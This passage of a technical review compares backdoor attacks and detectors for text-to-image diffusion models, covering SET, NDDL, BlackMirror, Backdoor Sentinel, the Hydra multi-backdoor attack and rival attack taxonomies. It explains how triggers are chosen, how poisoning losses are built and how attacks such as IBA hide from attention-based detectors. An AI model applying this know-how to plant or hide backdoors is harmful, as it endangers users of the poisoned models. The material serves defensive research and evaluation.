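A factor below 1 spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, and a factor above 1 concentrates it. SET uses factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, and measures how far each one moves the output during the first five denoising steps. It learns from 1,000 clean prompts which combinations of changes are normal, and flags prompts whose changes fall outside that range.

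A case with only two tokens shows why a trigger might matter. If the tokens have weights p₁ and p₂, scores a and b, and values v₁ and v₂, the output changes with λ at the rate

p₁ · p₂ · (a − b) · (v₁ − v₂)

when λ is 1. With weights of 80% and 20%, this is about 0.22 times the difference between the values. With 99% and 1%, it is about 0.05 times the difference. A trigger that takes nearly all the attention would therefore make the output less sensitive to scaling, though other backdoors could make it more sensitive. Li and colleagues prove that scaling separates the average responses to clean and triggered prompts if their sensitivities differ. They do not prove that a backdoor must cause such a difference.

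They tested the detectors on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts per attack. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so guessing would score 50. The last column is for Zhang and colleagues' Invisible Backdoor Attack (IBA), whose trigger is a sentence pattern.

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 99.9 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 36.3 | 40.9 |
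| T2IShield, CDA | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 5.5 |
| DAA, better version | 96.0 | 82.0 | 97.3 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| NaviT2I | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 70.8 | 54.9 |
| UFID | 37.4 | 99.9 | 28.7 | 49.0 | 13.7 |
| SET | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 83.4 | 92.9 |

CDA scores 5.5 on IBA, which is much worse than guessing. The triggered prompts therefore still differed from the clean ones, but in the opposite direction from the one CDA treats as a sign of an attack. IBA's training includes a term that makes triggered attention patterns resemble ordinary ones, and this term may have made them look even more ordinary than those of clean prompts.

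SET scored high on IBA, but its accuracy there was only 64.9%. It ranked the prompts well but put the threshold in the wrong place. The method is also very sensitive to its settings. Its average AUROC was 95.1 with 1,000 clean prompts and five denoising steps. This dropped to 61.8 with 800 prompts and 44.5 with 1,200, and using seven denoising steps reduced it to 68.3. A defender who has no triggered prompts can't find out which settings work, so SET would probably do worse in practice.

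### Learning normal denoising

A method from September 2026 uses more than attention. NDDL, which Li and colleagues describe in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, records the cross-attention, the half-finished picture and the predicted noise at each step. It summarises them in a vector rₜ that contains measures such as how widely attention is spread. A small network G, trained only on clean prompts, predicts how this vector will change:

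r̂ₜ₊₁ = rₜ + G(rₜ, t)

NDDL averages the squared prediction errors over windows of five steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. It flags the prompt if the score is too many standard deviations above the average for clean prompts.

For each attack, Li and colleagues used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, accuracy was 99.0% for BadT2I, 98.5% for EvilEdit, 98.2% for both MasqLoRA and Rickrolling, and 96.8% for STEBA. On Stable Diffusion XL, it ranged from 97.2% to 98.7%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, they tested only Rickrolling, and accuracy fell to 91.2%.

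These figures combine missed triggers with false alarms, but they still give an upper limit on the false alarms. An accuracy of 98.2% means 36 mistakes in 2,000 prompts, so at most 3.6% of the 1,000 clean prompts raised an alarm. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the limit is 17.6%. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when triggers are rare. At 1%, a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

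On BadT2I, NDDL's accuracy was between 59% and 64% when it used only one of its three sources of information, and 99% when it used all three. This fits the idea that a backdoor leaves traces in several parts of the process. However, all five attacks tested had a fixed character, word or phrase as the trigger. Li and colleagues did not test the harder cases of IBA, which uses sentence patterns as triggers, and SemBD, which uses meanings.

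The NDDL and SET experiments also produced conflicting results for NaviT2I, whose accuracy on EvilEdit was 94.8% in the NDDL experiments and 61.2% in the SET experiments. The two teams used different prompt collections and slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, but a gap this large makes it risky to compare detectors across papers.

### Comparing the picture with the prompt

A customer of an online image service can't inspect attention maps, but UFID needs only the service's inputs and outputs. It makes several slightly altered versions of an input, generates a picture from each, and flags the input if the pictures are too similar. This method applies to both noise and prompts, so UFID can be used against both kinds of trigger.

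This defence works well only when the target is always the same image. In the SET experiments, its AUROC was 99.9 for VillanDiffusion, which produces a fixed image, and below 50 for the other four attacks. If a trigger turns dogs into cats, changing the rest of the prompt still changes which cats appear and where.

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing the objects in the picture with those in the prompt. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A model that processes images and text lists the objects in the picture several times, and the method keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. If a user asks for a dog on a sofa and gets a cat on a sofa, the sofa matches, the cat is new and the dog is missing.

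A mismatch doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since image generators often add things that the prompt doesn't mention, such as trees. BlackMirror therefore removes matching objects from the prompt, generates more pictures and checks whether the mismatch persists. A tree will probably be missing from some of these pictures, while the cat should keep appearing as long as the trigger is still in the prompt. BlackMirror checks for patches and styles separately.

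This procedure assumes that the attack leaves something in the prompt unchanged and that removing objects does not remove the trigger. The second assumption is reasonable when the trigger is an odd character, but SemBD's trigger is a whole scene, and removing one object, such as a sofa, might keep the backdoor from activating.

Li and colleagues also report T2IShield's precision, the share of flagged prompts that contained a trigger. For BadT2I, it was 73% when the target was a different object, 29% for a patch and 11% for a style. For Rickrolling, it was 74% when the attack replaced the whole prompt and 40% when it changed the style. These comparisons keep the attack method the same and change the target. But several figures match fractions with small denominators, such as 2/7 and 1/9, so T2IShield may have flagged only a few prompts in those tests.

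### Does Backdoor Sentinel cross the divide?

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, use a signal that every noise-predicting diffusion model produces, with or without a prompt. They measure how much the predicted noise changes between neighbouring steps:

change at step t = mean squared error between ε̂ₜ and ε̂ₜ₋₁

In a normal run, the predicted noise changes in a regular way from step to step. A trigger tends to cause a jump at the steps where it pulls the picture towards the target. The detection method estimates the mean and standard deviation for each step from 500 clean prompts, then flags a prompt if any step exceeds its limit. Each limit is between 2.5 and 6 standard deviations above the mean, with more standard deviations allowed at the steps where clean runs vary least, to reduce false alarms. An auditor needs the log of predicted noise but not the model's weights.

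The table gives the accuracy of three detectors on Stable Diffusion v1.4, sorted by type of target.

| Attack | Target | UFID | NaviT2I | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, captions | Fixed image | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| BadT2I, one token | Part of the picture | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, sentence | Part of the picture | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| PaaS, DreamBooth | Particular object | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |
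| EvilEdit | Different object | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |

All three detectors did best on the fixed-image attack. Wang and colleagues explain that this kind of attack disrupts the whole generation process, while an attack on part of the picture leaves the rest as varied as usual. They also found that the DreamBooth backdoor acts mainly in the middle and later steps, which would explain why NaviT2I, which checks the early steps, missed it.

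The method's baseline depends on the guidance setting, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, so an auditor needs a separate baseline for each setting. An attacker can also train the model to keep neighbouring predictions similar. This reduced detection but visibly damaged the pictures.

Wang and colleagues also used the same log to repair the model. After finding one suspicious prompt, they expanded it into 100 variants and retrained the model only on the part of the denoising process where the jumps occurred, using pictures from another model as a guide to what the prompts should produce. Across four attacks, the average success rate fell from 84.9% to 1.5%, with almost no change in FID on clean prompts.

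All of these tests used text triggers, so they don't show whether Backdoor Sentinel also detects triggers in the noise. BadDiffusion could be a difficult case. The share of the trigger in its denoiser's prediction falls only from 0.50 to 0.48 over the first 500 of 1,000 steps, so the trigger itself would add little to the difference between neighbouring predictions. Any jump would have to come from the target as it appears.

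### Which axis predicts detection best?

Trigger modality determines which defences a defender can use. A cross-attention detector cannot check a model that takes no prompt, and Elijah cannot detect a word trigger because it searches for a shift in the noise. For both word and noise triggers, though, detection results range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing.

The part of the model that the attacker changed is a poor predictor of which defence will detect the attack. Rickrolling and IBA both retrain the text encoder, but CDA's AUROC was 99.9 for Rickrolling and 5.5 for IBA. BadT2I and DreamBooth both retrain the U-Net, but NaviT2I's accuracy was 91.4% for the single-token version of BadT2I and 52.7% for DreamBooth. EvilEdit, which edits the cross-attention matrices directly, was hard to detect in two sets of experiments and easy to detect in a third.

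The type of target is the best predictor of the three, especially for defences that examine the output. UFID's results depend on it almost entirely, and it also limits which noise-trigger attacks Elijah can detect. The evidence is weaker for defences that examine the model's internals, because most experiments change the attack method and the target together.

Even the type of target doesn't explain the difference between Rickrolling and IBA. Both can replace the whole prompt with the attacker's text, and they would have the same ticks in the survey table. But IBA has a less conspicuous trigger and a loss term that hides the trigger's effect on attention.

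## What gaps does the table reveal, and how do other classifications compare?

The ten attacks in Truong and colleagues' table have only four different patterns of ticks:

| Trigger | Model | Components changed | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Unconditional | Dataset, loss, diffusion processes | BadDiffusion, TrojDiff |
| Image and text | Both | Dataset, loss, diffusion processes | VillanDiffusion, InviBackdoor |
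| Text | Conditional | Dataset | BiBadDiff, BAGM, SBD |
| Text | Conditional | Dataset, loss | Rickrolling, BadT2I, PaaS |

### Seven columns, three of them informative

The survey table records these patterns in seven columns of ticks, but several of the columns match. The columns for image triggers, unconditional models and diffusion processes have ticks for the same attacks, as do the columns for text triggers and conditional models. The dataset column has a tick for every attack. The ticks for image triggers, text triggers and the loss function are therefore enough to fill in the other four columns.

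Information theory gives a way to measure this. Two of the patterns each cover 20% of the attacks and two cover 30%, so the ticks carry

H = −2 · 0.2 · log₂ 0.2 − 2 · 0.3 · log₂ 0.3 ≈ 1.97 bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Telling all ten attacks apart would take log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits.

Some of the overlap reflects how diffusion models work. For example, a text trigger needs a model that takes a prompt, and a trigger in the starting noise needs a changed forward process. But some of it comes from doubtful entries. The survey's description of InviBackdoor does not support its tick for text triggers. Without that tick, InviBackdoor would be an image-trigger attack on both kinds of model, and the trigger columns would no longer match the conditioning columns. PaaS has a doubtful tick for the loss function, and without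 it PaaS would have the same pattern as BiBadDiff, BAGM and SBD. These two corrections would raise the number of patterns from four to five.

Truong and colleagues also contradict the table when they discuss future research. They write that backdoor attackers must modify the diffusion processes, the loss function and the training data, but by their count only four of the ten attacks change all three.

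### Which of the empty combinations are possible?

An attack can use image triggers, text triggers or both. It can work on unconditional models, conditional models or both, and it can change any subset of the three components, including none. That makes 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 combinations, of which 68 are empty.

For image generators, 24 of the 72 combinations are impossible because they pair a text trigger with a model that takes no prompt. This limit does not apply to masked language models, as ShadowMask shows. An attacker who poisons only the training data of an unconditional model cannot use a trigger in the starting noise, but can use one in a photograph.

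Attacks outside the table have filled several of the other gaps, some of them as early as 2024:

| Trigger | Model | Components changed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Unconditional | Dataset | DIFF2, when the attacker only poisons data |
| Image | Conditional | Dataset | StegaStamp watermark in an editing model, ordinary loss |
| Image | Conditional | Dataset, loss | Parasite |
| Image and text | Conditional | Dataset | The experiments on backdoor modality collapse |
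| Text | Conditional | None | EvilEdit |

Three of these five use only image triggers, and all three hide the trigger in a photograph. The survey table groups such triggers with patterns in the starting noise, which makes image triggers seem to require more changes than they do.

Some gaps exist mainly because of how the survey defines its columns. No attack in the table changes the loss function without also changing the dataset. Such an attack is hard to imagine, because the trigger has to appear during training, and any example that contains it counts as altered data. The table also has no attack that changes the diffusion processes but not the loss, although TrojDiff arguably belongs there, because its denoiser still learns to predict plain noise.

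A more substantial gap is that the table has no attack that uses a noise trigger in a text-to-image model. Chou and colleagues derived a loss for this but did not test it. Someone may have tried it since, although an attacker who can put the trigger in the prompt has little reason to put it in the noise.

### Sorting attacks by the part of the model

The survey's text groups the attacks under the denoising model, the conditional model and personalisation. The first two are parts of a system, while personalisation is a training method that can change either one. Truong and colleagues put BadT2I under the conditional model, even though they note in the same passage that it fine-tunes the U-Net.

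*Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by listing the parts directly. It places Rickrolling under the text encoder, BadT2I under the U-Net, and BAGM under the tokenizer, the text encoder and the U-Net, which match BAGM's surface, shallow and deep versions. It also lists EvilEdit under both the text encoder and the U-Net, which looks wrong because EvilEdit edits only matrices in the U-Net.

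Their terms for triggers are confusing. A "visible" trigger is one that the attacker adds to the prompt, and an "invisible" trigger is an ordinary word that was already there, such as "coffee". By this definition, BadT2I's usual trigger is visible, although it is a zero-width space that nobody can see.

Zhang and colleagues also name two gaps that don't fit in Truong and colleagues' table. One is dynamic triggers, whose pattern and position vary between inputs. InviBackdoor's editing version comes close, since it makes a different trigger for each photograph. The other is a backdoor that the attacker adds by changing the model's structure instead of its weights, which researchers have done with classifiers.

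### One objective for every attack

*BackdoorDM* describes attacks with a single formula. Write M(y, ε) for the picture that a clean model makes from prompt y and noise ε, and M̂ for the backdoored model. The attacker minimises

L = α · L_text + β · L_noise + γ · L_utility

L_text = sum of ‖M̂(y with trigger, ε) − π(M(target prompt, ε))‖²

L_noise = sum of ‖M̂(y, ε with trigger) − π(M(y, target noise))‖²

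L_utility = sum of ‖M̂(y, ε) − M(y, ε)‖²

For an unconditional model, y is empty. The attacker can use the function π to alter the clean model's picture, for instance by adding a patch or replacing the picture with a fixed image. If π changes nothing, the target depends entirely on the target prompt. The benchmark then distinguishes three classes by whether the attacker adds to the user's prompt, deletes part of it or replaces part of it.

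| Attack | α | β | γ | How the target arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, TrojDiff | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Supplied images |
| VillanDiffusion | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Supplied images |
| BadT2I, patch | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Supplied images |
| BadT2I, style | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Text addition |
| BadT2I, object | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Text replacement |
| Rickrolling, one attribute | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | Text addition |
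| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | Text deletion or replacement |
| EvilEdit | 1 | 0 | 1 | Text replacement |

The weights α and β carry the same information as the survey's two trigger columns. The classes of text change are new, and they separate versions of one attack that the survey puts in a single row.

The formula describes what the attacker wants, but few of the attacks use it directly as a training objective. It compares finished pictures, whereas Rickrolling compares encoded texts and BadT2I compares noise predictions. The three weights alone do not specify which part of the model to change. The benchmark also gives no weights for InviBackdoor, BiBadDiff or PaaS, three of the nine attacks it implements.

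The formula also cannot describe a backdoor that needs triggers in both the prompt and the noise, though it can describe a model in which either trigger works alone. L_text pairs a triggered prompt with ordinary noise, L_noise pairs triggered noise with an ordinary prompt, and no term covers an input with both triggers. The formula also does not include a photograph that the model receives as a separate input.

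### Two attacks under five schemes

*Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider field. It sorts threats to diffusion models into privacy, robustness, safety, fairness, copyright and truthfulness, and puts backdoors under safety. For each attack, it lists the attacker's knowledge, the models attacked, the effectiveness and the limitations. The text also separates attacks on unconditional models from attacks on conditional ones.

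All five listed backdoor attacks are "white-box", meaning the attacker has full access to the model. The column is therefore no more useful for telling these attacks apart than the survey's dataset column. It could have helped if the list had included BiBadDiff or SilentBadDiffusion, whose attackers may never have access to the victim's model.

BadT2I and VillanDiffusion show how much the schemes differ:

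| Scheme | BadT2I | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Survey table | Text trigger, conditional, dataset and loss | Both triggers, both kinds of model, all three components |
| Survey text | Conditional model | Denoising model |
| *BackdoorDM* | Three entries: patch, object, style | Fixed image, with separate unconditional and conditional entries |
| Wei and colleagues | White-box, conditional, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | White-box, both kinds of model, DDPM, LDM and NCSN |
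| Zhang and colleagues | Visible trigger, U-Net, three types of target | Not covered |

The classifications disagree about which part of the model BadT2I changes, and Zhang and colleagues correctly identify it as the U-Net. The classifications also disagree about which models VillanDiffusion works on. Wei and colleagues include latent diffusion models, which are missing from the survey's row.

The schemes also differ on InviBackdoor. Truong and colleagues list it for both unconditional and conditional models, while *BackdoorDM* lists it for unconditional models only. Li and colleagues, who created it, attacked both kinds, so Truong and colleagues are right about the method as a whole. *BackdoorDM*'s entry fits the version run in that benchmark, which used an unconditional model trained on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues include the similarly named Invisible Backdoor Attack but not InviBackdoor.

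### Hydra: many backdoors in one model

Truong and colleagues suggest that attackers could resist trigger inversion by putting several triggers in one model. If a defender reconstructs one trigger and removes its effect, the others still work. They present this as a direction for future research, but two attacks in their table, Rickrolling and BAGM, had already used several triggers.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, tested hundreds of backdoors at once. They consider a published model that several attackers fine-tune one after another without coordinating. Each attacker wants a trigger that turns one concept into another, so that a prompt for sunglasses, for example, produces a sandwich. The word for sunglasses should work normally without the trigger, and the trigger should not affect other concepts. When a model learns too many conflicting associations, all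 its pictures can get worse, an effect earlier researchers called implosion.

Their attack, Hydra, first searches for a good trigger among rare words from the prompts in LAION. Each candidate t gets a score:

s(t) = λ₁ · alignment − λ₂ · drift − λ₃ · concentration − λ₄ · interference

All four quantities come from the text encoder. Alignment is how similar a triggered prompt is to the target prompt, and drift is how far the trigger moves a prompt from its original meaning. Concentration is how similar triggered prompts are to each other, and interference is how much the trigger disturbs prompts about other concepts. The weights have to balance alignment against drift, because a prompt can't move towards "sandwich" without moving away from "sunglasses".

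A genetic algorithm then improves the candidates over several rounds. It keeps the best words, combines or alters the spelling of others, and replaces each result with the nearest word on the list.

Training has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains the text encoder together with a small classifier that recognises which injected concept, if any, a prompt contains. A second loss brings the encoded prompt close to the encoded target picture. In the second stage, the attacker trains the text encoder and the U-Net with the ordinary diffusion loss. Some training captions contain a trigger in an unrelated context and are paired with a normal picture, so the model learns not to react to the trigger alone.

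In the main experiment, eight attackers used the same method in turn on Stable Diffusion v1.5, sharing between 50 and 500 pairs of concepts. Wang and colleagues compared Hydra with four attacks already described and with Nightshade, which poisons a model's response to particular prompts. The table gives results for LAION, using CLIP to evaluate the images. The first figure in each cell is for 50 pairs and the second for 500.

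| Attack | Success rate | Accuracy without the trigger | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 95.9% | 18.7 |
| EvilEdit | 75.2% / 19.3% | 56.2% / 18.6% | 40.1 / 80.9 |
| Rickrolling | 73.6% / 62.2% | 90.1% / 79.2% | 21.4 / 22.5 |
| BAGM | 62.2% / 60.3% | 74.7% / 55.8% | 21.1 / 21.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 1.0% / 1.1% | 29.2% / 28.9% | 20.7 / 23.2 |
| Nightshade | 82.2% / 90.8% | 80.8% / 56.7% | 22.1 / 21.6 |
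| Hydra | 96.2% / 95.1% | 93.9% / 93.4% | 18.9 / 20.1 |

As the number of pairs grew, Hydra hardly changed, but EvilEdit damaged the model badly. EvilEdit changes the same few matrices with each edit, so later edits may well undo earlier ones.

The comparison has some weaknesses. EvilEdit's figures are identical to the last decimal on all of the study's three datasets, although the clean model's figures differ, so EvilEdit's probably come from a single test. VillanDiffusion is meant to produce one fixed image, which may explain why it failed at replacing concepts. A picture counted as correct if its CLIP score was above the 25th percentile for clean pictures. About a quarter of clean pictures should fail that test, but the clean model scored 95.9%, so the threshold may have come from a different set of pictures. Human judges gave Hydra 97.5% at 500 pairs, but they looked at only 100 pictures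 per model, too few to cover every pair.

On ImageNet, Hydra's accuracy without the trigger rose from 61.7% with 50 pairs to 90.1% with 500. If backdoors interfere with each other, accuracy should fall as their number grows. Wang and colleagues do not explain why it rose instead.

They also tested whether Hydra's backdoors survive other attacks. Six attackers, each using a different method, shared 50 pairs. Hydra's success rate was 95.4% when it was applied last, 91.1% when it was applied fourth, and 85.1% when it was applied first. Later fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened the backdoors gradually, and LoRA training weakened them less than training all the weights did.

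Both the trigger search and the special training contributed to the results with 50 pairs:

| Trigger | Training | Success rate | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 75.8% | 41.7% |
| Chosen by search | Ordinary | 91.7% | 81.7% |
| Random | Two-stage | 81.7% | 25.0% |
| Chosen by search | Two-stage | 96.2% | 93.9% |

The choice of trigger mattered more than the training for keeping ordinary pictures intact. With random triggers, the two-stage training actually made them worse.

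Wang and colleagues tested two versions each of the detectors T2IShield and DAA and reported F1 scores from 8% to 66%. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger with the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags. If half of the test prompts contained a trigger, a detector that flagged every prompt would score 67%.

None of these tests involved trigger inversion, so Truong and colleagues' reason for using several triggers remains untested. Hydra does show that many backdoors can work in the same model, which their strategy requires. But there may be far fewer than 500 triggers, because Hydra's search returns one trigger for each set of concept pairs. Eight attackers might use as few as eight triggers, which would leave fewer to find for a defender who could reconstruct word triggers.

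### Columns for a revised table

A revised table should replace most of the survey's columns with six others.

A column for where the trigger enters would replace both trigger type and conditioning. Its possible entries are the starting noise, a photograph to which the software adds noise, and a separate input such as a prompt. The column would also show when the attacker has to change the forward process, which the labels "image" and "text" don't show reliably.

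A backdoor may need only one trigger to activate it, or it may need several elements together in the input. SilentBadDiffusion needs a full list of descriptions, and Hydra needs a trigger and its assigned concept. BiBadDiff responds to an ordinary request. For an attack with several triggers, the activation entry should be based on testing each trigger alone.

An attacker can control some of the training data, the model's weights, or both the weights and the sampler. The survey's dataset, loss and process columns don't distinguish BAGM from BiBadDiff or TrojDiff from BadDiffusion, and their entries depend on how researchers write their equations.

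**Which part carries the backdoor.** A user needs this to know which part to replace when repairing the model.

The **type of target** predicted detection best among the properties compared across defences. *BackdoorDM*'s five types are a good start, but they need more types for whole scenes and for events that develop over a video.

The table should list the sampler each attack needs in its own column, separate from the model category, because the user's choice of sampler alone can disable a backdoor.

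The column for main application could go, since most of its entries only name the model's ordinary task.

| Attack | Trigger enters through | Activated by | Attacker controls | Part | Target | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Starting noise | One pattern | Weights | U-Net | Fixed image | Random only |
| TrojDiff, horses | Starting noise | One pattern | Weights and sampler | U-Net | Class of images | Attacker's code |
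| InviBackdoor, editing | Separate photograph | One faint pattern | Weights | U-Net | Fixed image | Ordinary |
| BiBadDiff | Prompt | Ordinary request | Some data | Whatever the victim trains | Patch, wrong subject | Ordinary |
| BAGM, deep | Prompt | Ordinary word | Weights | U-Net | Branded object | Ordinary |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | Prompt | One character | Weights | Text encoder | Whole scene | Ordinary |
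| BadT2I, object | Prompt | One character | Weights | U-Net | Replaced object | Ordinary |
| EvilEdit | Prompt | One phrase | Weights | Key and value matrices | Replaced object | Ordinary |
| Hydra | Prompt | Trigger and its concept | Weights | Text encoder and U-Net | Replaced object | Ordinary |

Rickrolling and BadT2I have identical ticks in the survey table, but in this report's table they differ in both the part the attacker changes and the target. BiBadDiff and BAGM also have the same ticks as each other in the survey table, but they differ in four columns of this report's.

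Each row should describe one tested version of an attack instead of a whole paper. *BackdoorDM* does this for several attacks, with two entries for VillanDiffusion and three for BadT2I. The survey combines the noise and caption versions of VillanDiffusion in a single row.
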